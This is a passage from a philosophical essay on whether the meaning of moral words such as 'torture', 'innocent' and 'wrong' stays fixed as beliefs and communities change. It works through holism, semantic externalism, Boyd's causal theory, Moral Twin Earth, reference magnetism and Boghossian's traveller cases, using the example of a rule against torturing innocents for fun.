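The two-factor view applies holism only to narrow content, the internal part of meaning, and not to reference, or wide content. The torture rule could then keep forbidding the same acts while Anna's inferences changed. When she denied that waterboarding is torture, she would be contradicting what she used to believe. But narrow content, not reference, explains her behaviour. If her narrow content changes enough, she may let a guard waterboard a captive for amusement with a clear conscience, although her rule still forbids it.

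Defenders of this view also need to explain what connects a word's narrow content to its reference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor and Lepore asked them why a word couldn't have the narrow content of "water" and refer to the number four. Unless something rules this out, a person might have all the usual thoughts about torture but a rule that refers to something else.

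Akeel Bilgrami's contextualist version instead distinguishes all the beliefs a person associates with a word from the few that matter in a particular conversation. A host and a guest may have very different beliefs about sugar, but when the host offers some with coffee, it matters only that sugar is sweet and has a certain look and texture. They share those beliefs, so they mean the same thing by "sugar" in that conversation. In the same way, if the question is whether a gang may burn a kidnapped stranger for amusement, Anna's change of mind about waterboarding is irrelevant, and she can apply the same rule as before.

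This helps less when the question is whether waterboarding is torture, because the belief that has changed is the one that matters. Bilgrami would leave disputed beliefs out of the shared meaning, so Anna and her earlier self could still disagree. Shared false beliefs raise another difficulty. If two people both believe that all sugar comes from sugar cane, and this matters in their conversation, Bilgrami's view seems to make them right. Two guards who agree that every member of a despised group is guilty would then also be right, and the torture rule, as they mean it, would not protect a captive who belongs to that group.

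On a social version of holism, the beliefs and inferences of a whole group determine what its members mean. Anna could then revise her own beliefs as often as she liked without changing the rule. If her community still counts waterboarding as torture and she does not, she is wrong. But someone has to say which group counts, and whether its experts or its majority determine what words mean. A group's beliefs also change every day, and a strict holist will say that each change affects every word in the language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that this version has trouble explaining how the group's preferred usage could itself be mistaken. If the whole community came to believe in inherited guilt, the captive would again lose the rule's protection.

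Robert Brandom's normative version of meaning holism ties a word's meaning to the inferences people ought to make with it, not the ones they actually make. Chemists have changed their minds about gold, but the inferences they should have made about its atomic number stayed the same. Some correct inferences do change, however. People should infer that gold is worth less per ounce than platinum only while platinum costs more, and a change in price presumably doesn't alter the meaning of "gold". Some defenders of the view therefore tie meaning to inferences that would still hold if circumstances were different.

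This version would give the torture rule the most protection. If people ought to infer "he is innocent" from "he has done nothing wrong", the rule protects the captive from the despised group even when nobody around him makes that inference. But with moral words, which inferences people ought to make is often a moral question. To know whether her rule covers dogs, Anna would have to know whether she should count a harmless animal as innocent. Lillehammer similarly argues that two people who agree about all the non-moral facts may apply the word "justice" by different criteria, and that choosing between those criteria is partly a matter of values. Anna's rule might therefore keep the same content throughout her life without her ever being sure what that content was.

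## Externalism: reference fixed by the world and the community

Semantic externalists hold that what a person's words and thoughts are about depends partly on her surroundings or community, not only on her beliefs. A holist who thinks a whole community determines what its members mean already accepts part of this. If externalists are right about moral words, Anna might revise her beliefs about torture many times without changing which acts her rule forbids.

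### Water, names and arthritis

In the 1970s Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and taps looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, which he called XYZ. People there speak what sounds like English and call the liquid "water". Most philosophers judge that their word refers to XYZ and ours to H2O. Väyrynen's *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* gives the usual explanation, that a different liquid causes the use of "water" on each planet.

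Putnam set one version of his Twin Earth story in 1750, when nobody on either planet knew the composition of the liquid they called "water". A person on Earth and her counterpart on Twin Earth could have had matching beliefs about "water" and still have been talking about different things. Putnam thought that someone who points at a glass and says "this liquid is called water" assumes the word applies to whatever is the same liquid as most of what people around her call "water". Whether something is the same liquid depends on its composition, even if nobody knows what that is. So when chemists found that water is a compound and not an element, they gave up an ancient belief about water but were still talking about the same liquid.

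Saul Kripke reached similar conclusions about names. Suppose that all someone believes about the logician Kurt Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagines that Gödel actually stole the proof from an unknown man called Schmidt. The name "Gödel" would still refer to Gödel, so the belief would be false. If the name referred to whoever fitted the belief, it would refer to Schmidt and the belief would be true. Kripke argues that a name refers to its bearer because speakers pass it on to one another in a chain that leads back to the person first given the name.

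Kripke also argued that names and words for natural kinds designate rigidly, meaning they pick out the same thing or kind in every possible situation in which it exists. If Earth's lakes had contained XYZ instead of H2O, they would not have contained water. Rigid designation doesn't by itself keep a word's reference the same over time, because it concerns what a word, as people use it now, picks out in other possible situations. If everyone started using "water" for gin tomorrow, the word might designate gin just as rigidly. On Kripke's account, the chain of communication preserves a word's reference when beliefs change.

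Tyler Burge's best-known example, from 1979, brings in the community. A patient has many true beliefs about arthritis, such as that he has had it for years in his wrists and ankles. He tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor replies that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, so nobody can have it in the thigh, and the patient accepts this. Burge concludes that the patient had a false belief about arthritis, rather than a true belief about some other condition that only he called "arthritis". Burge then imagines the same man in a community whose doctors also use the word for certain pains in the thigh. Nothing inside him would be different, but his belief would be about another condition, and it could be true.

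Anna resembles this patient when she says that waterboarding isn't torture. If people around her use "torture" for the deliberate infliction of extreme suffering, including terror, her word refers to the same thing. What she says is then false, and her rule still forbids waterboarding a captive for amusement. Her belief that guilt passes to every member of a group would also be a false belief about guilt, and the rule would still protect the captive from the despised group.

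Burge's patient accepts his doctor's correction, but Anna might refuse to be corrected. If she announced that from now on she would use "torture" only for pain like that of organ failure, she would in effect have a new word with the old spelling. But people who narrow a moral word usually claim, as the Justice Department's lawyers did in 2002, to be reporting what it already means, and that claim can be false. Burge's example gives less reason to think the meaning will stay fixed if everyone comes to agree with Anna. Once doctors, judges and newspapers all apply her stricter standard, the community's word may come to refer to the narrower kind of act.

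### Moral concepts that people only partly grasp

Sawyer (2014), in *Minds and Morals*, gives the world more authority than the community. Two people may have different beliefs about what penguins eat and where they live, but both are thinking about penguins, partly because both have seen or heard about real ones. Sawyer treats the concept of a penguin as public and thinks people grasp it better the more they know about penguins. Experts usually grasp it best, but they don't determine how people ought to apply it, since they can be badly wrong about penguins too.

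Sawyer extends this to moral concepts with an example from Mark Greenberg. Alice, a philosopher, develops a theory on which liberty is the fundamental value and equality has no value. She decides that fairness is really just equality, and stops believing that fairness is a reason to do anything. She can still tell fair procedures from unfair ones as well as other people can, but unfairness no longer makes her indignant. Sawyer concludes that Alice still has the concept of fairness but grasps it incompletely, and that a moral judgment is bound to motivate a person to some extent only if she fully grasps the concepts in it.

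On this view, a whole society that believed in inherited guilt would be wrong about guilt, and its members' rule against torturing innocents could still protect the captive. But Alice's case also shows that a judgment can keep its content and lose its influence. Someone might still correctly judge that a captive is innocent and feel no reluctance to hurt him. Sawyer's theory also presupposes that moral concepts refer to objective moral properties. It doesn't require exceptionless moral principles, so it leaves open whether a rule that begins with "never" is true.

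A word's meaning can also change while the concept stays the same. Sawyer (2018) argues that some changes in meaning change the subject and others don't, and that when the subject stays the same, a concept keeps it the same. An externalist who follows her still has to decide which kind of change a narrower use of "torture" would be.

### Boyd's causal regulation

Richard Boyd (1988) gave the most detailed account of how moral words could refer in the way "water" does. He thinks that moral properties are natural properties, and that people's use of "good" refers to whichever property regulates it. His formula, which he offers as rough, amounts to this:

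A term *t* refers to a kind *k* if and only if causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with *t* approximately true of *k*.

The formula applies only to what Boyd calls nondegenerate cases. Väyrynen interprets this restriction to mean that speakers' initial beliefs must be close enough to the truth, and their reasoning reliable enough, for their later beliefs to improve. Boyd adds that a term refers to a property only if some people are fairly good at finding out about the property in ordinary circumstances and what they say with the term reflects this.

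For "torture", the mechanisms might include survivors' testimony, medical examinations and trials. If these tend to make what people say using the word closer to the truth about inflicting extreme suffering, then the word refers to inflicting extreme suffering, even when the speaker hasn't heard the testimony. On Jackman's account, the reference of Anna's word depends on her current beliefs, whereas on Boyd's it depends on how people's beliefs tend to change over time, so a period of bad beliefs affects the reference less.

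Boyd allows for very large mistakes. He thinks Newtonian physicists were talking about mass and energy even though they were badly wrong about space and time. He also thinks that people who defended slavery or the divine right of kings were talking about the same subject as their critics, and that influences such as self-interest had distorted their views.

### Moral Twin Earth

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons objected in the early 1990s that this makes moral words too much like "water". They imagined Moral Twin Earth, where people use "good", "right" and "wrong" to judge actions and give these judgments great weight in deciding what to do, as we do on Earth. Suppose that a consequentialist property, such as producing the most happiness, causes people on Earth to use "right" as they do. On Moral Twin Earth, the cause is a property from Kant's ethics, acting on a principle one could will as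 a universal law.

An Earthling says it is right to kill an innocent person to save many lives, and a Twin Earthling says it isn't. According to the causal theory, they are talking about different properties and may both be correct. This result is acceptable for "water", since visitors from Earth would readily conclude that the local word meant XYZ. But Horgan and Timmons think it is much more natural to say that the two people disagree about what is right. They infer that moral words don't get their reference the way "water" does.

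The dispute matters for moral fixed points even though both communities would presumably accept the torture rule. If different properties regulate their uses of "wrong", they accept the same sentence but make different judgments with it. Each community's rule would stay fixed only on the property that happened to regulate its own usage. An outside critic could not tell its members that they were mistaken about wrongness, because she would be using "wrong" for something else. People within one community could also come to make a different judgment with the same sentence if the causes of their usage changed over the centuries. *Realism, Metasemantics, and Risk* introduces the term "metasemantic risk" for the possibility that words like "wrong" would have referred to something else in different conditions.

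### Replies to Moral Twin Earth

Dowell (2014), in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*, grants for the sake of argument that people have the intuition Horgan and Timmons describe, but denies that it is evidence about what moral words mean. Someone who judges that XYZ isn't water is applying a word she knows how to use. To judge Horgan and Timmons's case, she has to decide whether a word in an imaginary language means the same as one of hers, which requires a different skill. An English speaker can talk about elms without knowing what would make a foreign word mean "elm".

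Dowell supports this with facts about how children learn. The average child knows about sixty thousand words by the end of high school, having learned many of them from a single encounter. A blind child may recognise water by its taste and feel, and a sighted child by how the ocean looks, yet both can talk about water with other people. Since children learn moral words early, using "wrong" competently can hardly require the skills of a linguist translating an unknown language.

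This is a good reason to distrust the intuition, but the two communities may still be talking past each other. Dowell removes an objection to the causal theory, but someone with a moral fixed point still has to accept the theory's implications.

Väyrynen argues that Boyd's theory implies less than its critics suppose, because they overlook his requirement that speakers be able to find out about the property their word refers to. If both communities keep reasoning without bias about what is "good" and their views converge, the same property was very likely regulating both words from the start, so even on the causal theory the communities were disagreeing about it. If they reason this way and their views never converge, at most one community is getting closer to the truth about goodness. In that case "good" must play a different role in the other community, or its members must have started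 with worse beliefs or used less reliable methods. Väyrynen thinks any such difference makes it unclear whether both communities are talking about goodness.

The reply handles the original thought experiment fairly well. But it also makes whether the two communities share a subject depend on where unbiased reasoning would eventually lead, which nobody in either community can check.

In *Normative reference as a normative question*, Golub gives a more extreme example that is harder for Boyd's theory, a community whose morality is about preserving personal honour and eliminating impurity. Little of what its members say using "wrong" is true of wrongness, so on Boyd's theory their word must refer to something else or to nothing. Boyd's defenders can accept that, but then a visitor who told the members that their cruelties were wrong would be talking about a different subject from theirs.

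Golub discusses an amendment proposed by Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, under which a moral word would refer to whatever morally significant kind regulates its use. People would need the best moral theory, not only science, to identify such kinds. The amendment probably avoids the Moral Twin Earth problem, but Golub argues that proposals of this sort don't yet explain radical disagreement. Anna would also have to do some moral philosophy to learn what her own rule is about.

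Other philosophers question whether disagreement requires a shared meaning. In *Moral Kombat*, Elliott and Isserow (2024) imagine that Sonya calls policies promoting gender inequality wrong, and that Kano, who comes from another world, says they aren't. They argue that whether the two really disagree depends on their attitudes, and that they can disagree even if their sentences don't conflict. David Plunkett and Tim Sundell had already argued that people who mean different things by a word can still disagree, for example about how to use it. Kavetski (2025) argues that this reply fails to rescue naturalist moral realism, the view that moral facts are objective natural facts. Even if the reply succeeds, it helps little with a moral fixed point, because two people can oppose each other while their rules forbid different acts.

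### Referential stability

Some philosophers accept the intuition about Moral Twin Earth and look for a theory of reference that explains it. Such a theory would have to support referential stability, the thesis that any concept playing a given practical role picks out the same property. Williams, in *Normative Reference Magnets*, states a precise version for "wrong", whose practical role is a connection with blame. Judging an act wrong makes a person blame whoever did it, unless she thinks they had an excuse, and judging that it isn't wrong stops her from blaming them.

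Williams assumes, for illustration, that Kant was right that acting wrongly is violating the categorical imperative, Kant's supreme moral principle. Referential stability then means that any concept with this connection to blame refers to violating the categorical imperative, even if a utilitarian holds it.

Williams retells the Moral Twin Earth story with two communities. Citizens of Utilitas blame anyone who passes up the option that would produce the most pleasure. Citizens of Kantopia blame anyone whose action they could not will as a general law. Kantopians say that killing an innocent person to save many lives is wrong, and citizens of Utilitas say that it isn't. If the thesis is true, they are contradicting each other about a single property, and on Williams's assumption the Kantopians are right.

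According to referential stability, "wrong" keeps its reference as long as it keeps its role. Anna could check whether judging an act wrong still makes her blame the person who did it, which could help her notice if her use of "wrong" slid towards "impolite".

### Reference magnetism

One explanation of referential stability draws on David Lewis. Many strange interpretations would make a person's firmest beliefs true, so those beliefs alone don't determine what her words refer to. In the version of Lewis's solution that philosophers usually discuss, some properties are easier to refer to because they are more natural, meaning closer to the basic divisions in the world. Green is more natural than "grue", which applies to green things first observed before a certain date and to blue things first observed after it. The correct interpretation best balances fitting what people say with assigning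 natural properties to their words. Philosophers call these natural properties reference magnets.

Lewis seems to have measured naturalness by distance from physics, which would give moral properties little magnetism. Williams recounts that Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson instead count the basic properties of any serious science as fully natural, and include moral theory among the sciences. Invented scores out of 10 illustrate how this could work in Utilitas and fail in a community of egoists.

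| Community | What "wrong" might refer to | Fit | Naturalness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitas | Failing to maximise pleasure | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Utilitas | Violating the categorical imperative | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Egoists | Failing to maximise one's own interests | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| Egoists | Violating the categorical imperative | 4 | 10 | 14 |

In Utilitas, "wrong" refers to the same property as it does in Kantopia, because the Kantian property's greater naturalness outweighs its worse fit with what people there say. Williams objects by appealing to the case of the egoists. Maximising one's own interests may be a basic property in economics or psychology. If so, it is as natural as any moral property, and it fits what the egoists say much better. Their "wrong" would then refer to failing to serve one's own interests, even though they connected the word with blame in the usual way. Williams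 thinks that no adjustment to the idea of naturalness is likely to help, since the adjusted idea would have to admit the right moral property and exclude the basic properties of every other science.

### Williams's radical interpretation

Williams's own explanation is a version of radical interpretation, which starts from what a person does and experiences and works out what she believes and wants. The correct interpretation is the one that best accounts for her dispositions to act, given her experience. Williams holds that this is the interpretation that makes her as responsive as possible to good reasons for what she believes, feels and does. Making her as consistent as possible is not enough, because a consistent person could have a basic desire for a saucer of mud, or expect the world to explode tomorrow after an ordinary day.

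His main example is Sally, a convinced utilitarian, and he tries to work out what her concept W refers to. When she learns that Harry cheated in his exams, she judges that this was W and blames him, but when she learns that he voted tactically, she judges that this wasn't W and doesn't blame him.

1. The correct interpretation of Sally makes her as responsive to reasons as possible.
2. That interpretation also makes the connection between her W judgments and blame as reasonable as possible.
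3. A person who responds well to reasons blames someone directly on judging an unexcused act wrong. She doesn't do so on judging that it has some feature an act could have without being wrong.
4. She withholds blame directly on judging that an act isn't wrong. She doesn't do so on judging that it lacks some feature a wrong act could lack.
5. So W refers to wrongness.

The third step rules out failing to maximise pleasure, since an act can do that without being wrong if Kant was right. The fourth rules out anything too narrow, such as deceiving people out of self-interest. Harry's vote might be wrong without involving deception, so the absence of deception would be a poor reason not to blame him. Likewise, if W in Utilitas referred to failing to maximise pleasure, more of the citizens' beliefs would be true, but their habit of blaming people would be unreasonable. Williams gives reasonableness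 priority over truth, whereas Jackman's principle of charity maximises true beliefs.

The second step doesn't hold for everyone. Williams describes another person, Suzy, who moves straight from "this act fails to maximise pleasure" to "this act is W", and nothing could persuade her to stop. No interpretation makes both this habit and her habit of blaming people reasonable, so it is indeterminate whether her W refers to wrongness. Sally reached her utilitarianism by considering cases and arguing with people she trusts, so her mistake is reasonable. Williams restricts referential stability to people like Sally and regards Suzy as a rare exception.

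Dogramaci (2021), in *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery*, replies that most people are like Suzy. The average homophobe just judges that gay sex is wrong, without inferring it from a religious doctrine, and mentions the doctrine if someone asks for a reason. If Dogramaci is right, Williams's restricted thesis doesn't cover most ordinary disagreements. Dogramaci finds it plausible that rival communities have different moral concepts. An Aztec who says it is permissible to cut out a sacrificial victim's heart, and an ancient Egyptian who says it isn't, might then both be right.

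Dogramaci is probably right that most moral judgments are quick, but a quick judgment can still be open to change. Someone who condemns an act at once but reconsiders when a friend objects is closer to Sally than to Suzy. Neither philosopher offers data on how many people are like that.

The homophobe example also raises the question of how bad a person's moral views can be before "wrong" loses its reference. Williams discusses Sarpek, a Klingon from a society much like the one in Golub's example, who blames Theresa for being kind. If Sarpek's upbringing made his moral beliefs reasonable, the argument applies to him as it does to Sally, and he is mistaken about wrongness. If beliefs like his are never reasonable, his case may be like Suzy's. Even so, Williams can explain how someone with Sarpek's views might be thinking about wrongness, which is difficult to do on Boyd's theory.

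On Williams's account, Suzy's case has the awkward consequence that holding a moral judgment fixed is safest when the judgment is true. Someone with a moral fixed point will apply "wrong" to certain acts whatever she learns, which is very like Suzy's habit. If the acts really are wrong, her habit is reasonable on the reading that "wrong" refers to wrongness, so it does no harm. But if she held it fixed that mercy is wrong, her habit could make it indeterminate whether her word "wrong" referred to wrongness.

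Anna also can't use the account to discover which judgments are true. Its third and fourth steps are claims about when blame is reasonable, and she would need to know what wrongness is to apply them. In *Against Metasemantics-First Moral Epistemology*, Hambly and Yeo argue more generally that a theory of what moral words refer to can't justify conclusions about what is right or wrong.

*Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), a response to the philosopher Timothy Williamson, raises a further doubt about how much reference can settle. A visitor to Moral Twin Earth might know all about both goodness and the property that people there call "good", and still have to choose which of the two to consult when deciding what to do.

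### The least stable word in the rule

Williams argues that the reference of "wrong" is stable and suggests in passing that personhood might be another normative reference magnet. Neither would do much to protect the captives in Anna's examples, because "wrong" doesn't help determine which acts the torture rule forbids. For the rule to stay fixed, its other words must keep their reference too. If "torture" came to refer to something narrower, the rule would forbid fewer acts even if "wrong" kept its reference.

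The meaning of "for fun" is fairly secure, since the phrase describes an ordinary motive and a new theory of amusement is unlikely to change what it refers to. People will misapply the phrase to their own conduct, but externalism was never meant to prevent such mistakes.

"Innocent" may be more stable than it looks. Sawyer includes guilt in her list of moral concepts, so a society could be wrong about who is guilty. One could also extend Williams's argument, though he doesn't. Suppose that judging someone innocent stops a person from punishing them. The property that makes this reasonable is presumably not deserving punishment. If only wrongdoers deserve it, the captive from the despised group is innocent, and Anna is mistaken about him. But if she moves straight from "he belongs to that group" to "he is guilty", and nothing could persuade her to stop, she is like Suzy, and it may be indeterminate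 whether her rule protects him. The extended argument would also make dogs innocent, since they don't deserve punishment either.

"Torture" is the hardest of these words to give a fixed reference. Chemists could discover water's composition, which settles whether XYZ is water. Suffering has causes in the nervous system, but it comes in degrees, and neuroscientists are unlikely to find a boundary at which it becomes severe enough to count as torture. Reference magnetism doesn't help much, because a slightly higher threshold is about as natural as a slightly lower one.

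Williams's method also works less well for "torture" than for "innocent". Suppose that judging a practice to be torture makes a person refuse to take part in it, whatever the benefits. That refusal would be reasonable if "torture" referred to inflicting extreme suffering, but equally reasonable if it referred to enslaving people. The word's role in guiding action therefore doesn't pick out a single property. One could also require the word to apply to burning, electric shocks and similar acts, but then its reference would depend on sample cases, and someone would have to say what the samples have in common.

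"Torture" may therefore be more like "arthritis", a word whose reference depends partly on how a community classifies things. Anna's own mistakes would then not change what the word refers to, but her community's mistakes might. She also belongs to more than one community, and lawyers who follow the treaty against torture use the word more narrowly than her neighbours do.

On Boyd's theory, the reference of "torture" is somewhat more secure, because it depends on what would correct people's use of the word over time. A community could adopt too strict a definition for some years without changing what the word refers to, if survivors could still describe what had happened to them and others would revise their views in response. If a government kept its prisons secret and discredited everyone who left them, those corrections would stop, and it would be much less clear that "torture" still referred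 to what the prisoners had suffered.

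## How a rule's content can change unnoticed under externalism

If the world or the community determines what "torture" refers to, Anna can revise many of her beliefs without changing what her rule forbids. But if her surroundings or her community changed, her rule could come to forbid different acts even though all her beliefs stayed the same. This would be even harder to notice than a change that began with one of her own revisions, because she would have no revision to look back on.

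### Peter and the two lakes

Tyler Burge, who devised the arthritis example, also imagined someone who is secretly moved between Earth and Twin Earth and stays in each place long enough to pick up its concepts. *The transparency of mental content revisited* (Boghossian, 2010) discusses a version in which the traveler, Peter, never discovers that he has moved. Most philosophers agree that his word "water" still refers to H2O when he arrives on Twin Earth. Externalists generally accept that after some time it comes to refer to XYZ, at least when he talks about what is around him. But when he remembers a lake that he saw on Earth, it seems natural to say that he is still thinking about H2O. In that case, he has two concepts but believes he has one.

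Suppose that Peter stands by a lake on Twin Earth and reasons as follows.

1. There was water in that lake (the one he remembers).
2. There is water in this lake.
3. So there is water in both lakes.

If "water" means one thing in the first line and another in the second, the inference is invalid. It is like arguing that banks lend money and this river has two banks, so the river has two lenders. Anyone who made that mistake could discover it by thinking about what he meant by "bank", but Peter cannot discover the change in "water" this way, however long he thinks.

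Peter's case violates a principle that Boghossian calls the transparency of mental content. Under this principle, if two of a person's thoughts have the same content, she must be able to know this without observing the world around her, and the same holds if their contents differ. Peter's case violates the second part. Boghossian's *Further thoughts on the transparency of mental content* describes a case that violates the first. A boy called Paul learns the word "chat" from his French nanny without ever seeing a cat, and comes to believe that all chats have tails. Later he meets his English cousins' tailless Manx cat and concludes that not all cats have tails. If he defers to other speakers about both words, the two words express the same concept, so he has contradicted himself and can't find this out by reflection.

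This matters to Boghossian because he wants to distinguish people who lack information from people who reason badly. He thinks a rational person can avoid simple fallacies by introspection alone. Peter can't avoid this one, yet he seems rational and merely ignorant of where he is. These three claims can't all be true. Faria (2015) points out that Boghossian calls Peter's inference invalid only to show what externalists have to accept, as a step in an argument against externalism.

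### Anna makes the same mistake

Suppose Anna, with her original beliefs, moves to a country where people speak English but use "torture" only for pain like that of organ failure. Nobody mentions the difference. If she defers to the people around her for long enough, an externalist about the word should say that it comes to mean what they mean by it. She still believes that waterboarding is torture, but that belief was true at home and is now false, and her rule, as she now expresses it, no longer forbids waterboarding a captive for amusement.

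The captive is no worse off yet, because Anna still believes that waterboarding is torture and would refuse to take part. But if a colleague told her that it isn't torture, he would be correct here, though he would have been wrong at home. If she accepts his correction, as Burge's patient accepted his doctor's, she might reason as follows.

1. The rule I adopted years ago forbids only torture.
2. Waterboarding isn't torture.
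3. So the rule I adopted doesn't forbid waterboarding.

If "torture" has its old content in the first premise, where she is remembering, and its new content in the second, both premises are true and the conclusion is false. She has then made Peter's mistake, and so she may let a guard waterboard a captive for amusement.

Boghossian observes that if Burge is right about the role of the community, people mix concepts in this way all the time, as they drift between groups with different linguistic norms. Anna might do so without emigrating, just by taking a job at an agency whose lawyers use the stricter definition.

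### What memory preserves

Burge replied to Boghossian that Peter doesn't equivocate. When a person uses a remembered premise in an argument, what Burge called preservative memory keeps the premise's concepts the same through the rest of the argument. If Peter begins with the lake on Earth, "water" refers to H2O in all three lines. His inference is then valid, and his mistake is believing that the lake in front of him contains H2O.

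Jessica Brown objected that on this view the concept Peter uses depends on which premise he happens to think of first. Anna's argument shows how odd that is. If she begins by remembering her rule, "torture" has its old content throughout, so the second premise is false. If she begins with her colleague's remark, the word has its new content throughout, and the first premise is false, because the rule she adopted also forbade waterboarding. Preservative memory would make her reasoning valid in both cases, but she would still reach the same false conclusion, so it would not protect the captive.

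Memory might help more if it also preserved a rule's content over many years, though that goes beyond a claim about single arguments. The rule Anna remembers would then still forbid waterboarding, whatever her neighbours meant by "torture". But she would need some way to tell whether she was remembering the old rule or stating a new one in the same words.

Michael Tye once argued that Peter's new concept completely replaces the old one. This also removes the equivocation, but it is the worst outcome for Anna, since she could no longer think of her original rule even when she tried to remember it. Tye and Mark Sainsbury later argued that Peter is rational despite his invalid inference, because he reasonably treats his two uses of "water" as the same. They compare him to someone who hears that all reindeer have four legs and that Rudolph is a reindeer, and concludes that Rudolph has four legs,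 not realising that the speaker has switched to a man called Rudolph.

Boghossian doubts that Sainsbury and Tye can separate Peter from people who are merely careless. He mentions a television pundit who said he had been on welfare and food stamps and that nobody had helped him. Like Peter, the pundit behaved as though his thoughts were consistent, but a little reflection would have corrected him. The comparison suggests that others can blame Anna for her mistake if she could discover it by thinking harder. Thinking harder won't help, though, if she would have to find out how her new neighbours use "torture".

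### Simon and "ought"

Hambly (2024), in *The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument*, turns Peter's case into an argument against causal theories of moral and other normative concepts. Simon unknowingly moves from Earth to Normative Twin Earth, where people use "ought" in deliberation, advice and criticism just as people on Earth do, but a different property regulates their use. According to a causal theory such as Boyd's, Simon eventually acquires their concept while keeping his old one. He then reasons that James did what he ought to do, that John, whom he remembers from Earth, did what he ought to do, and that each of them has therefore done what he ought to do at least once.

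The causal theory implies that Simon has equivocated. Hambly finds it highly plausible that he hasn't, and concludes that the theory is wrong about "ought". The argument concerns one person's thoughts, so it doesn't depend on the judgment that people on two planets disagree, which Dowell and others question in the original Moral Twin Earth case.

Hambly doesn't use the same argument against externalism about "water", because it is less clear that Peter uses the word with a single meaning. Peter would need to know which planet he came from to learn what his word "water" refers to. Simon probably doesn't need to know this to learn what "ought" refers to. Hambly adds that if "ought" referred to whatever property people were in contact with when they introduced the word, the first people to use it couldn't have been wrong about what they ought to do.

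Someone might object that Simon would notice the difference. XYZ looks exactly like water, but people on Normative Twin Earth will sometimes say that people ought to do things Simon thinks they ought not to do. Hambly replies that Simon could still join in their practice, as people often adopt the standards of a new community. He also wouldn't have to conclude that they had a different concept, since people on Earth rarely conclude that when others apply "ought" differently. The difference could also be small, perhaps only that people on Normative Twin Earth care less about prudence.

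Hambly also considers the objection that reference magnetism might make "ought" refer to the same property on both planets, so that Simon never acquires another concept. Hambly asks what would make a normative property natural enough to attract reference in this way. If it is natural because it explains non-moral facts, as injustice might explain social unrest, a different property could explain them on the other planet. A society that is just by Kant's standards and one that is just by a utilitarian's are both unlikely to have the gross inequalities that cause unrest. If it is natural because it explains what people ought to do, moral philosophy does much to determine what "ought" refers to, and little remains of the causal theory.

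Hambly's replies are good, but the main argument rests on the judgment that Simon doesn't equivocate, and a defender of the causal theory can reject that judgment. It is also less firm for other words in the torture rule. "Wrong" resembles "ought", so if Hambly is right, a move to another planet won't change what it refers to. "Torture" seems closer to "water", because Anna might well need to know how people around her use the word to learn which practices it covers.

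### Finding out which planet you come from

In *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases*, Sinhababu (2018) asks what a person should conclude on learning what causally regulates their moral concepts. In the example, you wake up after crashing your spaceship, and an alien nurse tells you that you come from one of two similar planets. On C-Earth, total happiness regulates moral concepts, and on D-Earth, treating people as ends in themselves does. The nurse asks whether it is right to push a man off a bridge to stop a trolley that will otherwise kill five people. You answer that it is wrong, as people on D-Earth would. Investigators then establish that you come from C-Earth and that the crash has scrambled your moral judgment.

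Sinhababu thinks this news wouldn't settle whether pushing the man is right, though similar news would settle what water is. If you learned that you came from a planet where XYZ regulates the use of "water", you would accept that water is XYZ. Similarly, if you remembered your friend Ben as short but learned that the man who regulates your use of "Ben" is tall, you would accept that Ben is tall. Readers who find utilitarianism plausible can replace C-Earth with K-Earth, where "right" applies to killing strangers.

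In Sinhababu's other case, Grim Arc, you hope that your own society will shed its old prejudices, but politicians who openly defend them begin to win high office. You wonder whether respect for all people was only a brief exception, and whether sexism, racism and class prejudice will turn out to be the strongest influences on moral concepts over the whole of history. Even then, Sinhababu says, these prejudices wouldn't be right, whereas the causal theory implies that they would be.

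One could ask Anna the nurse's question about "torture". If she learned that everyone in her home community, including survivors and doctors, had always reserved the word for pain like that of organ failure, she might agree that waterboarding isn't torture in their sense. She would probably still think that a guard may not waterboard a captive for amusement, and decide that her rule needed different words. But she could decide this only because someone had told her that her community used the word differently than she did.

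### How quickly a community can carry a rule with it

Externalists don't say how long a change of this kind takes. Burge's traveller stays long enough to acquire the local concepts, and Boghossian says only that Peter's thoughts change "after a certain period of time". The time depends on how much weight earlier uses carry. Suppose, for illustration, that a word refers to whatever has caused most of a person's uses of it. If every year counts equally, a man who used "water" on Earth for thirty years must spend more than thirty years on Twin Earth before the word's reference changes. If a use loses half its weight every five years, the change takes just under five years.

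The same calculation works for a whole community. Suppose everyone had long used "torture" more broadly, then adopted the Justice Department's definition in 2002 and dropped it two years later. Under the five-year rule, the narrow uses would have carried about a quarter of the total weight when people dropped the definition, which isn't enough to change the reference. If every year counted equally, they would have carried much less.

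It also matters whom Anna defers to. If she let government lawyers decide what counted as torture, the memo could have changed her rule on the day they signed it. If she defers to everyone who has used the word, including people long dead, the change will take much longer. Even then, earlier usage doesn't fix a word's meaning for ever. Gareth Evans's example is "Madagascar", which once named part of the African mainland. Travellers mistook it for the name of the island, and although they meant to use it as others did, it now refers to the island.

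Jackman, whose moderate holism ties reference to a speaker's beliefs, gives a reason why a change in expert usage should not always change a rule's content. *Temporal Externalism, Deference, and Our Ordinary Linguistic Practice* (Jackman 2005) distinguishes two kinds of change. "Zipper" went from being a brand name to a word for any such fastener because the brand was so successful, not because anyone discovered something about zippers. But people stopped calling whales fish because they learned that whales have more in common with mammals. Jackman argues that people who defer to experts usually defer to the reasons behind the experts' usage and not to the usage itself.

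This gives the torture rule some protection. The 2002 memo's argument for its definition was bad, so Anna had no reason to defer to it. The newspapers were reluctant to use the word for waterboarding by Americans, but that gave her no reason either, if they were being cautious about taking sides. But a community may adopt a definition for bad reasons and keep it until nobody remembers them. Anna's grandchildren would learn the word from people who used it the new way, and they couldn't defer to reasons they had never heard.

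### When later usage settles earlier meaning

Jackman (1999), in *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards*, defends temporal externalism, the view that later usage can help determine what people meant earlier. He describes islanders who have seen no flying things except birds, which they call "aves". If they first see an aeroplane in the air, they will call it an ave, and when it lands they will conclude that not all aves are alive. If they first see one on the ground, they will say it isn't an ave, and when it takes off they will conclude that other things can fly. Either way, they will think they have always used the word that way.

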